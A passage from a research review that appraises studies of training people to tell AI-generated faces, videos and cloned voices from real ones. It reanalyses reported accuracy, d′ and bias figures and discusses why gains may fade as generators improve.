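An analyst who accepts more real photographs after training, and still catches as many fakes, must have become better at telling them apart. Greater suspicion alone can't explain this result, because it would lead the analyst to reject more real photographs.

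However, the figures of 9 and 14.2 points don't measure the effect of training. Half the analysts judged image set A before the session and set B afterwards, and the other half did the reverse. The right comparison is between trained and untrained analysts judging the same set. The percentages below follow from the coefficients Kamali and colleagues published.

| Image set | Real images correct, before → after | AI images correct, before → after | All images correct, before → after |
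|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 67% → 71% | 78% → 87% | 72% → 78% |
| Set B | 61% → 63% | 77% → 84% | 68% → 73% |

Accuracy rose by about six points on set A and five on set B, an average of 5.5. Analysts who went from set B to set A improved by about 10 points, from 68% to 78%, while those who went from A to B improved by about one, from 72% to 73%. The reported 9 points are the difference between these two improvements, and mainly reflect how much easier set A was.

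When results are compared on the same images, analysts improved by about eight points on fakes and three on real photographs. Kamali and colleagues' own signal detection analysis fits these smaller figures, with a significant rise in d′ of 0.36 and a slight, non-significant shift towards answering "AI". If the improvement had come mainly from real photographs, the shift would have been towards "real".

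The session probably made the analysts better at telling real images from fake ones, but not mainly by restoring their trust in real photographs. It may have avoided the usual loss of that trust because the presentation included seven real pictures with ordinary faults, such as compression marks and poor focus. The expert used these pictures to explain that a fault alone doesn't prove an image is AI-generated.

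The gain is also uncertain because the trial was small and had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could come from having already judged 40 images. Nobody tested the analysts again after that day. Before the session, they did about as well as members of the public had done on the larger collection the images came from, so their jobs gave them no obvious advantage.

### Learning from examples without a list

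People can also learn by looking at real and generated faces together, without being told what the flaws are. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) compared this implicit training with an explicit lesson on flaws. They presented the trial at ICWSM, a social media research conference.

The study's 237 US participants first judged whether 32 faces were real or generated. Half were real, and the rest were split between faces made by StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. One group then studied a tutorial on three kinds of flaw: odd accessories, blotchy skin texture and distorted backgrounds. A second group completed eight rounds in which they pressed one button to see three real faces and another to see a generated face with similar features. A third group did both. Everyone then judged another 32 faces, had a second session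 of the same training, and judged 32 more.

All three groups improved by similar amounts. On average, they caught 52% of the fakes before training, 71% after the first session and 70% after the second. Their accuracy on real faces fell from 64% to 59% and then to 57%. The d′ calculated from these averages rose from 0.41 to 0.79 and then slipped to 0.70, while response bias shifted from favouring "real" to favouring "fake" by a similar amount. The first session therefore improved people's ability to tell real faces from fake ones but also made them more suspicious, and the second session brought no further improvement in that ability.

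A second session did the most harm to people who studied only the list of flaws. Their accuracy on real faces fell from 59% to 54% between the first and second sessions, while the other two groups each lost about a point. The drop was steepest among people in the flaws-only group who had scored above the median at the start. They correctly identified 76% of real faces before training, 62% after one session and 54% after two. Luck contributed to their high first scores, so some decline was to be expected, but similar high scorers in the implicit group fell only from 78% to 72%.

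Chen and colleagues suggest that the flaws-only group became too suspicious because its tutorial contained no real faces. People learned what the background or skin in a fake could look like, but not how often real photographs look just as strange. Course designers can easily correct this by including real pictures with harmless oddities, as Kamali and colleagues did.

Explicit and implicit training differed less than their names suggest. The implicit group never saw the tutorial, but when asked afterwards what they had learned, 54% named at least one of the flaws it covered, which they had found by themselves.

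Chen and colleagues had no untrained group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) included one and found a much smaller benefit. They randomly assigned 184 people to a short training session or a control group. The two groups started with similar accuracy, and afterwards the trained group's accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher. Training again improved accuracy on synthetic faces and reduced it on real ones.

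### Judging the whole face

The untrained viewers in Gray and colleagues' trial had a negative d′. A person can score reliably below zero only by noticing a difference between real and generated faces and misinterpreting it.

Image generators learn what faces have in common from a huge collection of photographs, so the faces they produce tend towards the average. Scientific American describes these faces as a little too balanced and too conventional. Average faces look familiar and well proportioned, and people take those qualities as signs of a real person. As a result, people judge generated faces to be human more often than they do actual human faces, an effect researchers call AI hyperrealism.

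The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) draws on an earlier experiment, which suggests that people notice useful features but misinterpret them. Participants listed the features they had used to try to tell real faces from generated ones, such as proportions, lighting and emotion. According to the university, the participants could not tell the faces apart, but a computer model using the same features sorted them with 94% accuracy.

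Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, used this idea in a course that directed people's attention to six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) says that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones. The University of Aberdeen's announcement under the same title adds that they tend to look less emotional. An ordinary, slightly lopsided face with a strong expression is therefore more likely to belong to a real person.

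Dawel and colleagues had people attend to the six qualities and learn for themselves how these related to whether a face was synthetic, then tested them on new faces. All 45 participants improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. The best performers made almost no mistakes. Participants' confidence in their answers matched their accuracy only after the training.

Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about 50% or lower, so these participants must have begun near or below chance. The gain is still far larger than any in the trials of flaw lists. If the test contained similar numbers of real and generated faces, the gain can't be explained by participants becoming more suspicious, because answering "fake" every time would have scored only about 50%.

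A separate control study, in which people took the test twice, ruled out practice as an explanation. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the training online. In *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, MacLaurin (2026) quotes the team's director, Jim Tanaka, as saying accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in less than an hour. That could mean 30 percentage points (from 50% to 80%, for example) or 30% of the starting score (from 50% to 65%). His colleague Eric Mah said the Canadian participants improved "just as much" as the Australians, which fits the larger figure better. They also became faster, whereas in Gray and colleagues' trial, the people who learned about flaws took longer over each face.

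### DISCERN-AI and the case for reversing a judgment

A team in Southampton took a similar approach but gave people explicit rules. Their 15-to-20-minute course, DISCERN-AI, has three parts. The first covers features that mislead people, teaching that well-proportioned, familiar faces are more likely to be generated and memorable ones are more likely to be real. The second covers signs that people tend to overlook. Polished, high-quality pictures are more likely to be AI-generated, while quirky or distinctive faces are more likely to be real. The third tells people to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which do not help to distinguish real faces from generated ones.

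The plan for the course combined those rules with practice. In each block, trainees see real and generated faces that clearly illustrate one feature, guess which is which, and are then told the right answer. Feedback is probably more useful when people know which feature they are learning about. This may explain why it helps here but did nothing in Geissler and colleagues' trial, where participants practised on ten images with no guidance on what to look for. Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people got feedback on 128 faces and did not improve as they went along.

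In *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, Seabrooke, Pattni and colleagues (2024) tested the course on StyleGAN2 portraits in four preregistered experiments with 661 people. One experiment compared the same people before and after training, and another compared trained people with a control group that did an unrelated task. In the last two, people did either the control task or a shortened version of the course, and were tested immediately afterwards and again 20 days later.

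Untrained people scored below chance in every experiment, while trained people scored above it, both immediately after training and 20 days later. The University of Southampton reports that hit rates rose and false alarm rates fell, so the training didn't just make people more sceptical. The 20-day result is encouraging, particularly because people weren't expecting the second test. But "above chance" is a low standard that someone could meet by getting 55 out of 100 faces right.

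Results from Gray and colleagues' trial show why correcting a misjudgment can work better than teaching people a list of flaws. Untrained typical viewers had a d′ of −0.49, so reversing every answer would have given them +0.49. The group that learned about flaws reached only −0.07. In the side-by-side test, reversing every choice would have raised the untrained viewers' score from 42% to 58%, compared with 48% for people who took the course.

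People shouldn't reverse their answers as a general rule, because it would help only with pictures that people misjudge in this particular way. Someone looking at a stranger's profile photo can't know in advance whether it is one of them. Untrained people in Geissler and colleagues' trial already caught more than 60% of the fakes and accepted more than 80% of the real images, so reversing their answers would have made most of them wrong.

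The two courses also give conflicting advice about skin. Geissler and colleagues' tips describe glossy skin as a sign of a fake, while DISCERN-AI's advice is to ignore smooth skin. Each may be right about the images it was designed for, since one course dealt with pictures from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney and the other with StyleGAN2 portraits. Someone who took both would need to know which generator a fraudster had used to decide which advice to follow.

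Whole scenes also give people more to check. A picture of a crowded kitchen may contain a bad hand, a warped label and an impossible reflection, while a StyleGAN portrait shows little besides a head. This probably helps explain why flaw tips worked better for Geissler and colleagues than for Gray and colleagues, and why whole-face training has had its best results on portraits.

Dawel and colleagues suggest that whole-face judgment could stay useful for longer than flaw-spotting, because it relies on a general bias in AI systems rather than on particular mistakes. They have not yet tested it on faces from other kinds of generator or established how long the benefit lasts. Dawel points out that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws. The same objection applies to her method, because a fraudster can generate a hundred faces and choose one that is plain, uneven and easy to remember.

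It is also unclear whether the method would help against impersonation of a real person. A good face swap of a finance director keeps the director's proportions and asymmetries, so a viewer who judged them correctly would conclude that the face was human and miss that the caller was someone else.

### Video and the limits of still pictures

The meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 55.5% across all its results. It also pooled 15 results from experiments that tried to improve detection, where average accuracy was 65.1% (95% confidence interval 55.2% to 74.5%). Diel and colleagues report that the strategies worked especially well for video.

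The 15 results come from several kinds of help, so together they don't measure the effect of training alone. In some experiments, people practised with feedback, which is training. In others, an AI detection system gave them its assessment while they decided. A third strategy, caricaturisation, uses software to exaggerate the distortions in a fake video until viewers can see them easily. People who rely on a detector or on altered video haven't necessarily learned anything, and they lose the benefit when the software is missing or fails to detect the fake.

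The difference of nearly ten points also comes from comparing averages across different sets of experiments, with different fakes and participants, so it doesn't show how much the same people would have improved. The two confidence intervals overlap.

Direct tests of video training are scarce, and one of the clearest found no benefit. In *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, Somoray and Miller (2023) showed 454 people ten real videos and ten deepfakes. They gave a randomly chosen group a list of visual signs to look for, such as unusually smooth skin, and gave the others no advice. Participants classified about 61% of the videos correctly on average, with little difference between the groups. Kamali and colleagues cite this trial among several in which checklists did not consistently improve accuracy.

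However, Somoray and Miller's list contained no worked examples, and Geissler and colleagues found that the same tips were more effective with example images. A course that showed people short clips of each flaw, alongside real clips with similar oddities, might do better than the list. Somoray and Miller's result is strong evidence against giving employees a checklist, but weaker evidence against video training in general.

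Geissler and colleagues also describe an experiment in which both general media-literacy tips and specific tips about deepfakes made people find deepfake videos less credible. This is useful only if the tips don't also make people find real videos less credible.

Success with still faces may not carry over to moving ones. Gray and colleagues found that super-recognisers did better than typical viewers in every comparison, but they cite another study in which super-recognisers were no better at spotting deepfake videos. Movement gives viewers extra evidence, such as lips that don't match the words or a face that flickers when the head turns, but it leaves less time to inspect teeth, earrings and hairlines, the details that courses on spotting flaws usually cover.

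All the training gains reported by Gray, Geissler, Kamali, Chen, Rehman, Seabrooke, Dawel and their colleagues come from still pictures. Their main experiments, plus a repeat by Geissler and colleagues, involved about 3,500 people, nearly eight times as many as Somoray and Miller's video trial. Five of the seven teams used only portraits, with real photos of strangers and fakes of people who don't exist. The other two added wider scenes. None of the seven taught people to recognise a fake of someone they knew, or tested them during a live video call.

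## Training people to recognise synthetic speech

A course on fake voices has to teach different signs from a course on fake faces, because a listener on the phone cannot check visual details such as teeth or earrings. Researchers have run fewer training trials with voices than with faces, and the gains have been smaller.

### What a listener can be taught to hear

The most detailed course comes from Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (2024), in *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*. Two linguists on the team listened to 344 real and fake English clips and picked five features that often sounded different in the fakes:

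- **Pitch** that is oddly high or low, or that fluctuates strangely.
- **Pauses** that are missing, too long or too short, or that fall in the middle of a phrase.
- **Consonant bursts**, the small puffs of air in p, b, t, d, k and g. At the start or end of a word, a fake may leave the burst out, exaggerate it or cut it short.
- **Breaths**, which the course presented as a possible sign of real speech.
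- **Overall sound quality**, such as a tinny, robotic or compressed recording.

There are technical reasons to expect flaws like these. Sun and colleagues explain that models trained to minimise their average error tend towards typical speech and lose a speaker's peculiarities. Some systems also switch to a different accent on rare words. Automatic detectors became more accurate when Bhalli's team labelled the five features for them.

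People may not benefit in the same way from learning features such as breathing, because modern generators can produce several of them. Bhatti and colleagues added breathing or background noise to their AI scam calls where the software allowed it, and listeners took breaths as a sign of a human speaker. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) write in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* that listeners already rely on outdated signs of synthetic speech, such as robotic delivery and abnormal pauses or breathing. Students taught that breathing suggests real speech may trust a cloned voice more if it includes breaths.

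### A course on linguistic cues

Bhalli and colleagues tested their 15-to-20-minute module on undergraduates in nine classes. Six classes took the module, which included practice clips, and the other three read an article about deepfakes. The students judged 20 clips a month before the lesson and repeated the test a month after it. They could answer "real", "fake" or "unsure", and "unsure" counted as wrong.

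| Change between the two tests | Took the module (99 students) | Read the article (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Real clips correct | +3 points | +10 points |
| Fake clips correct | 0 | +3 points |
| All clips correct | +1 point | +4 points |
| "Unsure" answers | −2 points | −2 points |

"Unsure" answers fell by two points both among the students who took the module and among those who read the article. Bhalli and colleagues emphasise the fall in the module group, which was statistically significant. The fall in the article group was not, probably because that group was a third of the size. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the linguistic cues made students more decisive.

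Students became more decisive after the module, but this didn't make them more accurate. Before the module, they had answered "unsure" 353 times. When they heard those clips again, they correctly identified 85% of the fake ones but only about 20% of the real ones. Someone who had started answering "fake" when in doubt would produce much the same pattern. Bhalli and colleagues suspect that the module made students more sceptical.

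Their other positive finding is that students improved on the clips they had first been unsure about. The scoring made that almost inevitable, because it counted every initial "unsure" answer as an error, so accuracy on those clips could only rise. The comparison with the control group does not show that training improved detection, though Gohsen and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that training sessions can do so, and Sun and colleagues cite it as evidence of modest gains.

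The evidence is also too weak to conclude that the article worked better. Only four of the 20 clips were real, so the control group's ten-point gain comes to about 13 extra correct answers among 32 students. The researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual students, and only about half of the 264 enrolled students completed every stage.

General security training may not help much either. Nine of the 22 listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study had taken part in a cybersecurity awareness programme. They got an average of 6.4 of the 16 clips right, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

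### Hearing examples first

A simpler approach is to play people some fakes and let them work out the differences. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 529 English or Mandarin speakers. A randomly chosen half heard five clips identified as synthetic, which they could replay. The other half wrote about the uses and effects of synthetic speech. Everyone then judged 20 clips or 20 pairs of clips, without finding out whether their answers were right.

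Listeners who judged single clips caught 73% of the fakes and correctly identified 68% of the real recordings, with similar results in both languages. Hearing examples raised scores by 3.8 points. Confident answers counted for more in that score, so the gain doesn't mean that people got 3.8% more of the clips right. The chance that listeners would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip rose from 73.8% to 75.5%, where guessing would give 50%. That is a gain of about 0.08 in sensitivity (d′).

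The gain is small, but it probably reflects a better ability to hear the difference and not just more suspicion. It was about the same size when people heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence and had to choose the fake, a test in which suspicion alone doesn't help.

When people heard real and fake versions of the same words, they identified the fake 86% of the time, whereas their results on single clips would predict about 78%. The direct comparison evidently revealed flaws that they otherwise missed. Someone who receives a suspicious call, however, has no genuine recording of the caller saying those exact words.

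Without correction, listeners did no better on the last clips than on the first, and those who replayed clips more often were no more accurate. Listeners mentioned the same features, such as pauses and intonation, whether their answers were right or wrong. The conditions favoured the listeners, with only one speaker in each language and a speech generator that Mai and colleagues acknowledge was already dated.

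### A change in the brain but not in the answers

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave listeners more material and included real voices. Their 30 Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences, listened to about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI", and then judged 297 new recordings. The voices were those of three people and AI clones of them. A newer open-source system made rougher clones from short samples and closer ones after further training on a story each person had recorded.

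| Voices to tell apart | d′ before training | d′ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Human voices and all clones | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Human voices and rougher clones | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Human voices and closer clones | 0.27 | 0.34 |

For a listener with no bias towards either answer, the change in the first row is a rise from about 58% to 61% correct. None of the three gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but with only 30 listeners, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, especially with the rougher clones. It had no untrained group, so practice could also explain the gains. Yang and colleagues report that listeners became more inclined to answer "AI", perhaps because two-thirds of the labelled voices were AI-generated.

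The team also recorded electrical activity from the scalp and estimated how it followed the changing loudness of the speech. Before training, the responses to human voices, rougher clones and closer clones did not differ significantly. Afterwards, they differed at delays of about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. The team links the first two differences to the processing of speech sounds and the last to a later stage at which the brain combines information.

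Yang and colleagues conclude that the listeners' brains had adapted to differences that the listeners couldn't yet use, but the evidence is incomplete. The result was significant after training and not before, which doesn't prove that the difference grew, and the paper reports no direct test of the change. The main test also compared all three kinds of voice together, so differences between the two kinds of clone could have contributed to the result.

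Even if the training did change the brain's responses, that change does not yet protect anyone, because an accounts clerk decides whether to pay based on what she notices, and these listeners noticed little more than before. The differences emerged from averages over about 99 sentences of each kind and 30 people, whereas someone who takes a fraudulent call has a single voice to judge. The researchers also tried to classify the voices from the pattern of activity across the scalp, but their software did no better than chance.

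A longer course might be able to build on a response that doesn't affect a person's decision. Xiangbin Teng, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News (*Deepfake Detection*) that poor performance "may mean we're not yet using the right cues". Listeners heard the labelled stories passively, so a course that asked them to guess and then corrected them might teach them which differences matter. Yang and colleagues call for longer or more specialised training, but their results don't show that it would work.

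There was a physical difference to train on. Human speech varied more in loudness than the cloned speech at rates of about 5 to 12 times a second, roughly the pace of syllables and individual speech sounds. But the difference was already much smaller in the closer clones, which were trained on a single story of about 350 words. A fraudster with a longer recording of the target might reduce it further, leaving listeners even less to learn.

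Other studies have also found that people can respond differently to real and synthetic speech without reliably telling them apart. In *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues (2024) found that listeners' brains responded differently to real and cloned voices even though the clones partly deceived them. Erscoi and Kinnunen's 47 listeners rated the qualities of real and synthetic speech differently but were poor at marking the synthetic parts. The marking task probably exaggerated this gap, because a listener who recognised that a whole clip was synthetic but flagged one suspicious moment would have received credit for only a fraction of a second.

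### Practice with immediate feedback

In the online game run by Müller and Choong, players learned the right answer after every clip. Accuracy averaged 67.0% in players' first five rounds and 71.0% once they had played more than 15, levelling off after about 20. Müller and Choong treat the rise as learning, but it may partly reflect who kept playing, since players could leave at any time and their number fell from 1,768 at the start to 136 by round 50.

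If weaker players left sooner, average accuracy would rise without anyone improving. For example, if half the players always scored 72% and the other half always scored 62%, the average would be 67%. If the stronger players were three times as likely to continue past round 15, the average among those remaining would be 69.5%. This increase of 2.5 percentage points is more than half of the reported rise. For dropout to explain the whole rise, the stronger players would have to be nine times as likely to continue, which seems too large a difference. Accuracy also stopped rising after round 20 even though people kept leaving.

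Players may also have learned to answer "fake" more often, since about 65% of the clips were apparently fake. If a player's ability to tell real from fake stayed the same (d′ = 0.92) but they moved from no bias to a moderate lean towards "fake" (c = −0.3), their accuracy would rise from about 68% to 70%. They would do worse on ordinary phone calls, where nearly every voice is real.

The curve is therefore weak evidence that players got better at hearing the difference between real and fake speech. The paper reports only the combined curve, but Müller and Choong have published each judgment with an anonymous player number and a round number, so researchers could compare each player's early and late answers, separately for real and fake clips.

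Mai and colleagues' listeners got no feedback and didn't improve over 20 clips. That could mean feedback is essential. But the later scores in the game could also have risen because weaker listeners left early. That couldn't happen in Mai and colleagues' analysis of progress, where everyone had a fixed set of 20 clips to judge.

*Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), a study of video with sound, avoids the problem of participants dropping out. It had 110 people judge the same 40 videos twice, all from one collection, and the procedure included corrective feedback. Average accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. This gain of less than five percentage points is not impressive, since some participants may have remembered particular videos.

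### Years of professional listening

Brief courses might fail because they are too short. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two forensic voice examiners, who compare recordings for Czech criminal cases. Judging English speech by ear, the examiners caught 94% of the sentences in recordings made entirely with an older open-source system, but only 65% of those in recordings made entirely with a 2024 version of ElevenLabs.

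They still did better than the public on the ElevenLabs recordings. On a measure that rewards catching fakes and penalises false alarms, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.79, compared with 0.48 for 82 ordinary listeners. But they did worse than those listeners on recordings in which the older system had replaced just one sentence.

The two examiners made opposite mistakes in Czech, the language of their casework. One correctly accepted all 16 genuine sentences but caught only four of the 16 ElevenLabs sentences. The other caught all 16 fakes but accepted only five of the genuine sentences. Overall, they got 20 and 21 of the 32 sentences right. Neither was highly confident in any of their wrong answers.

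Two people are too few to represent a profession, and their work had trained them to judge whether two recordings share a speaker, not whether a voice is synthetic. Still, they could not reliably detect modern voice clones despite years of careful listening, so a 20-minute workplace module is unlikely to teach employees to do it.

### Why faces have produced larger gains

In Geissler and colleagues' face and scene trials, people given tips with example images had a d′ 0.2 to 0.4 higher than untrained people. In Mai and colleagues' speech trial, hearing examples raised d′ by about 0.08. The tests differed too much for an exact comparison, but no speech trial has produced a gain close to that in Dawel and colleagues' face training, where accuracy almost doubled.

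Part of the reason is that people judging StyleGAN faces often did worse than chance before training, so courses could correct their reversed judgments. Mai's and Yang's listeners already did better than chance without training.

Sun and colleagues' point about smoothed-out speech suggests that people could similarly be taught to distrust voices that sound too typical. But Bhatti and colleagues' listeners already distrusted smooth, polished voices, and this led them to reject human speakers.

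None of the speech trials set out to train people on phone-quality audio, although an ordinary phone line removes high frequencies that carry much of the sound of breaths and consonant bursts. Lancaster University's *Speech editions* (2026) describes a continuing online test of how line quality affects detection, with 1,681 scored responses by July 2026. The test measures people's existing ability and doesn't train them.

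None of the trials taught people to recognise clones of someone they knew. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) found that people told real speech from fake more easily when they were familiar with the speaker, and Yang and colleagues suggest testing clones of close friends. A firm could try such training by playing its accounts staff a mix of real and cloned recordings of its finance director and correcting their guesses. The clones would need to be convincing, because staff who practised only on poor ones might not learn to recognise better ones.

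## Whether trained skill survives better generators

A course can only cover fakes that existed when it was written. Its benefit may fade as trainees forget the lesson or as the fakes change. Forgetting looks like the smaller problem. When Guo and colleagues retested people after five months, accuracy had not fallen significantly in any of 20 comparisons, but all the fakes came from generators the course had covered.

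### How a cue loses its value

Mismatched earrings were once a good sign of a generated face, because GANs often drew a different earring on each ear. Chen and colleagues and Rehman and colleagues both taught people to check accessories. Guo and colleagues looked for mismatched earrings and other flaws in 100 faces from each of five generators.

| Generator | Year | Mismatched earrings | Mismatched glasses | Overly perfect style |
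|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | over 50% | over 50% | none seen |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | over 50% | over 50% | none seen |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | over 50% | over 50% | none seen |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 20–50% | none seen | over 50% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | none seen | none seen | over 50% |

The figures for earrings and glasses count only faces that wear them, so the samples are small. For example, if 30 of the GPT-5 faces wore earrings and none had a mismatched pair, the true mismatch rate could still be almost 10%.

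Mismatched earrings did not become steadily rarer. GRAM-HD, a GAN from 2023, still produced them in more than half of cases. They became rarer with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses diffusion, a different method in which a model turns random noise into a picture step by step. A fraudster who uses StyleGAN2 will still produce odd earrings, but fraudsters can choose other generators.

Developers also remove particular flaws on purpose. Nvidia designed StyleGAN3 to avoid "texture sticking", a fault in StyleGAN2 that leaves fine detail in place while the face moves. But Guo and colleagues found abnormal skin patterns in over half of the StyleGAN3 faces, compared with at most a fifth of the StyleGAN2 faces. A new generator can therefore introduce new flaws, which is the main reason to think retraining could work.

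Fraudsters can avoid visible flaws with existing generators by discarding bad pictures. Chen and colleagues did this when preparing their experiment. They generated 5,000 StyleGAN3 faces, and at least two of three researchers rated only 510 of them as high quality. A fraudster building a fake profile may need just one face, rather than the varied set the experiment required.

Poor picture quality hides some of the remaining flaws. *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020) reports an early experiment with StyleGAN faces in which people became less accurate as the resolution fell. Face size had a similar effect in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026). On one set of videos, people were right about 67% of the time when the face was small in the frame and 87% when it was large.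 A caller who sits far from the camera is therefore harder to judge.

### The limit on any detector

As a made-up example, suppose that 30% of fake profile photos and 10% of genuine ones show mismatched earrings, and that the photos contain no other clue. The best strategy is to answer "fake" whenever the earrings don't match. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake photos, this catches 30% of the fakes and accepts 90% of the genuine photos, for an accuracy of 60%. Practice can't improve on that, because there is nothing else to learn to spot.

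Total variation distance (TV) extends this reasoning to any kind of evidence. Any set of possible items, such as all photos with mismatched earrings, contains some share of the fakes and some share of the genuine items. TV is the largest difference between these two shares that any set can produce. It is 0 if fakes and genuine items have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. In the earring example, it is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

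Any rule for answering "fake" picks out a set of items. The hit rate H is the share of fakes in that set, and the false alarm rate F is the share of genuine items in it. So H − F can't exceed TV, a standard result that *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies to generated data. With equal numbers of real and fake items,

accuracy = ½H + ½(1 − F) = ½ + ½(H − F) ≤ ½ + ½·TV

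With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the best possible accuracy is 0.5 + 0.1 = 60%. If the impressions of fakes and genuine items follow two bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. The limit on the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F) also holds when fakes are rare. At this TV, someone who wrongly flags 5% of genuine callers can't catch more than 25% of the fake ones.

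Training moves a person towards the ceiling on accuracy, but better generators lower that ceiling. If a new generator cut the share of fakes with mismatched earrings from 30% to 20%, TV would fall to 0.1 and the ceiling to 55%. If the share fell to 10%, the same rate as in genuine photos, the ceiling would be 50%, and a trainee who had mastered the cue would do no better than someone who had never heard of it.

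People can perform poorly even when much better detection is possible. The computer model in the University of Southampton's account reached 94% accuracy on a test where people could not tell real faces from generated ones. If that test had equal numbers of each, the total variation distance (TV) between them was at least 0.88. Training therefore had plenty of room to improve people's accuracy, which may be why whole-face courses have worked so well on StyleGAN portraits. Nobody knows how much room for improvement is left with the best voice clones.

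The relevant total variation distance (TV) is between real items and the fakes people actually receive. A fraudster can lower it by discarding bad pictures. Compressing real and fake items in the same way can also lower it but never raise it, because anyone with the originals could have compressed them before judging.

Longer exposure can raise the maximum possible detection accuracy. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which is about AI-written text, cites a proof that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI output. Halving TV therefore requires about four times as many samples. If a listener could judge each of 25 independent clips correctly 60% of the time, the majority verdict would be right about 85% of the time. But 25 sentences from one phone call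 aren't independent, since they share a voice, a generator and a phone line. The fraudster can also hang up before the listener has heard that many.

Knowing the supposed speaker helps in a different way, because a colleague can compare the voice with the finance director's rather than only with human voices in general. A clone may sound human and still pause in places where the director never would. According to the same paper, checking who wrote a text is much harder without samples of the supposed author's writing. Knowing the person helps less as clones copy that person's habits more closely.

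The ceiling applies only to evidence in the picture, recording or call itself. A callback adds outside evidence, so it can expose an impostor even when TV is 0.

### Tests on generators that the course left out

The best test of lasting skill is to train people on one generator and test them on another. Chen and colleagues did this, although it wasn't their main question. All their training pictures came from StyleGAN3, but half the fakes in each test came from StyleGAN2. Their published averages imply the following results for the first training session.

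| Fakes | Caught before | Caught after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3, used in training | 68% | 84% | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| StyleGAN2, not used in training | 36% | 59% | 0.00 | 0.45 |

People trained on StyleGAN3 faces improved about as much in d′ on StyleGAN2 faces, which they hadn't studied, as on StyleGAN3 faces, so whatever they gained carried over. Chen and colleagues conclude that the skills did not carry over properly, because people still caught far fewer of the StyleGAN2 faces, but those faces were harder to catch even before training.

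This is an easy form of transfer, though, because Nvidia made both generators and trained them on the same collection of photographs. Practice may also explain part of the gain. The result provides little evidence about whether people trained on StyleGAN3 faces could detect faces from a diffusion model.

Rehman and colleagues' trial can't measure transfer to an unfamiliar generator, because their course covered flaws from both types of fake they tested, GAN and diffusion faces. It does show that one course can help with some fakes and do harm with others. Trained people caught 63% of the GAN faces, compared with 24% in the control group, and 95% of the diffusion faces, compared with 93%. But they also wrongly judged 37% of the real faces to be fake, compared with 22%. Calculated from these averages, d′ was higher after training for GAN faces (0.67, compared with 0.08 in the control group)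 but lower for diffusion faces (1.98, compared with 2.24). The trained group had become more suspicious without catching many more of the diffusion faces, which people already recognised. Each figure for fakes comes from only four pictures, so the small difference on diffusion faces may be chance.

Newer generators are not always harder for people to detect. Before any training, Guo and colleagues' participants correctly judged 88–89% of single images when the fakes came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 75–82% when they came from GPT-5 and only 57–58% when they came from StyleGAN2. This is probably because the newer pictures look too perfect, which people can see without zooming in. Guo and colleagues used the generators' unretouched output. A fraudster could instead ask for a badly lit snapshot, which might remove much of the advantage people have in detecting newer fakes.

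The newest video results involve no training. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 18 real clips and 18 fakes from Google's Veo 3 and two other recent systems, LTX Video and Wan VACE. They were right 60% of the time. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, this means the total variation distance (TV) between them was at least 0.2. The fakes therefore differed detectably from the real clips, and a trained viewer might do better. The clips showed historical scenes, film material and nature, not impersonation.

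Whole-face training might transfer better to newer generators because it relies on their general tendency to produce typical faces, but Dawel told the Australian National University that her team had so far shown the benefit only on StyleGAN faces. Guo and colleagues found that faces from newer generators look idealised, which is somewhat encouraging, but they did not test Dawel's course. None of the speech trials covered earlier trained people on one voice generator and tested them on another.

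### Whether software does better

Detection software has the same limit. It can use traces that people can't see or hear, but those traces can disappear too. *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (2023) describes an earlier detector that relied on the consistent way StyleGAN positions a face in the picture. It caught 99.5% of StyleGAN faces with a 1% false alarm rate, but only 86% of faces from another GAN-based service. It failed on faces from diffusion models, which don't have that alignment.

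Better methods can recover some of the loss. The same paper presents a detector that also worked on generators it wasn't trained on. In *Look Closer* (2026), a standard detector was 100% accurate on pictures of bedrooms, including fakes from a diffusion model called ADM. Its accuracy dropped to 65% when the subject matter changed but the fakes still came from ADM, and to 46% when the fakes came from an early version of Stable Diffusion. Training the detector on patches of each picture raised these figures to 87% and 84%. Much of the original drop came from the change of subject alone, so a detector can fail even on fakes from a generator it was trained to recognise.

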